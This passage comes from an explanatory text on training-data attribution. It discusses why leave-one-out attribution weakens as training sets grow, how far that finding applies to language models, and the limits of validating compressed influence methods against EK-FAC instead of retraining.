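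Similarity also became a less reliable guide to which training image caused a generated picture. If a model still produces a picture that most resembles a certain image without having trained on that image, the image can't have been the cause. Similarity led to such false attributions more often in larger training sets. In an earlier preprint, *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Dai and Gifford argued that leave-one-out analysis therefore no longer has a basis once a model has learned from enough data.

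Dai and Gifford found that attributability declined as the dataset grew, even when the omitted share stayed the same. They divided the dataset into 96 random parts and omitted one part at a time, so the decline was not only due to a single image being a smaller share of a larger dataset. But random parts of a dataset resemble each other, so the remaining parts can largely replace the missing one. If every page that states a fact is removed, the other pages may offer no substitute.

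It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. The influence scores for the 52-billion-parameter model in the first large study also suggested that its answers came from many texts, with little effect from any single one. But language models can learn rare facts, and a fact that appears on only a few pages must come from those pages. Attribution decay is probably a greater problem for widely shared knowledge and general skills than for unusual details.

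### Testing against EK-FAC instead of retraining

Hundreds of retraining runs usually take too much compute for models above a few billion parameters, so researchers often check a compressed method against uncompressed EK-FAC instead, as Heo and colleagues did for EOGP. They chose EK-FAC because, of the methods they tested that can handle models of this size, it had agreed best with retraining on GPT-2.

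They also tested on GPT-2 whether agreement with EK-FAC can substitute for the LDS. Across compression methods and storage sizes, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.95 when they compared the top-ranked examples and 0.84 when they compared whole rankings. Compressed methods that reproduced EK-FAC more closely therefore usually predicted the results of retraining better.

This supports using EK-FAC to choose between ways of compressing gradients. It is much weaker evidence of how accurate the scores are on a large model. Suppose a method's predictions correlate at 0.9 with EK-FAC's, and EK-FAC's correlate at 0.3 with the results of retraining. The method's own correlation with retraining could mathematically be anywhere between −0.15 and 0.69.

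The test can also penalise a method for being more accurate than EK-FAC. In the Bergson comparison, the average correlation with retraining was 0.979 for MAGIC and 0.295 for EK-FAC. If a single query had those values, the two methods' predictions for it could correlate with each other at no more than about 0.48. A researcher who used only EK-FAC as the reference would therefore rate MAGIC below a mediocre compressed version of EK-FAC.
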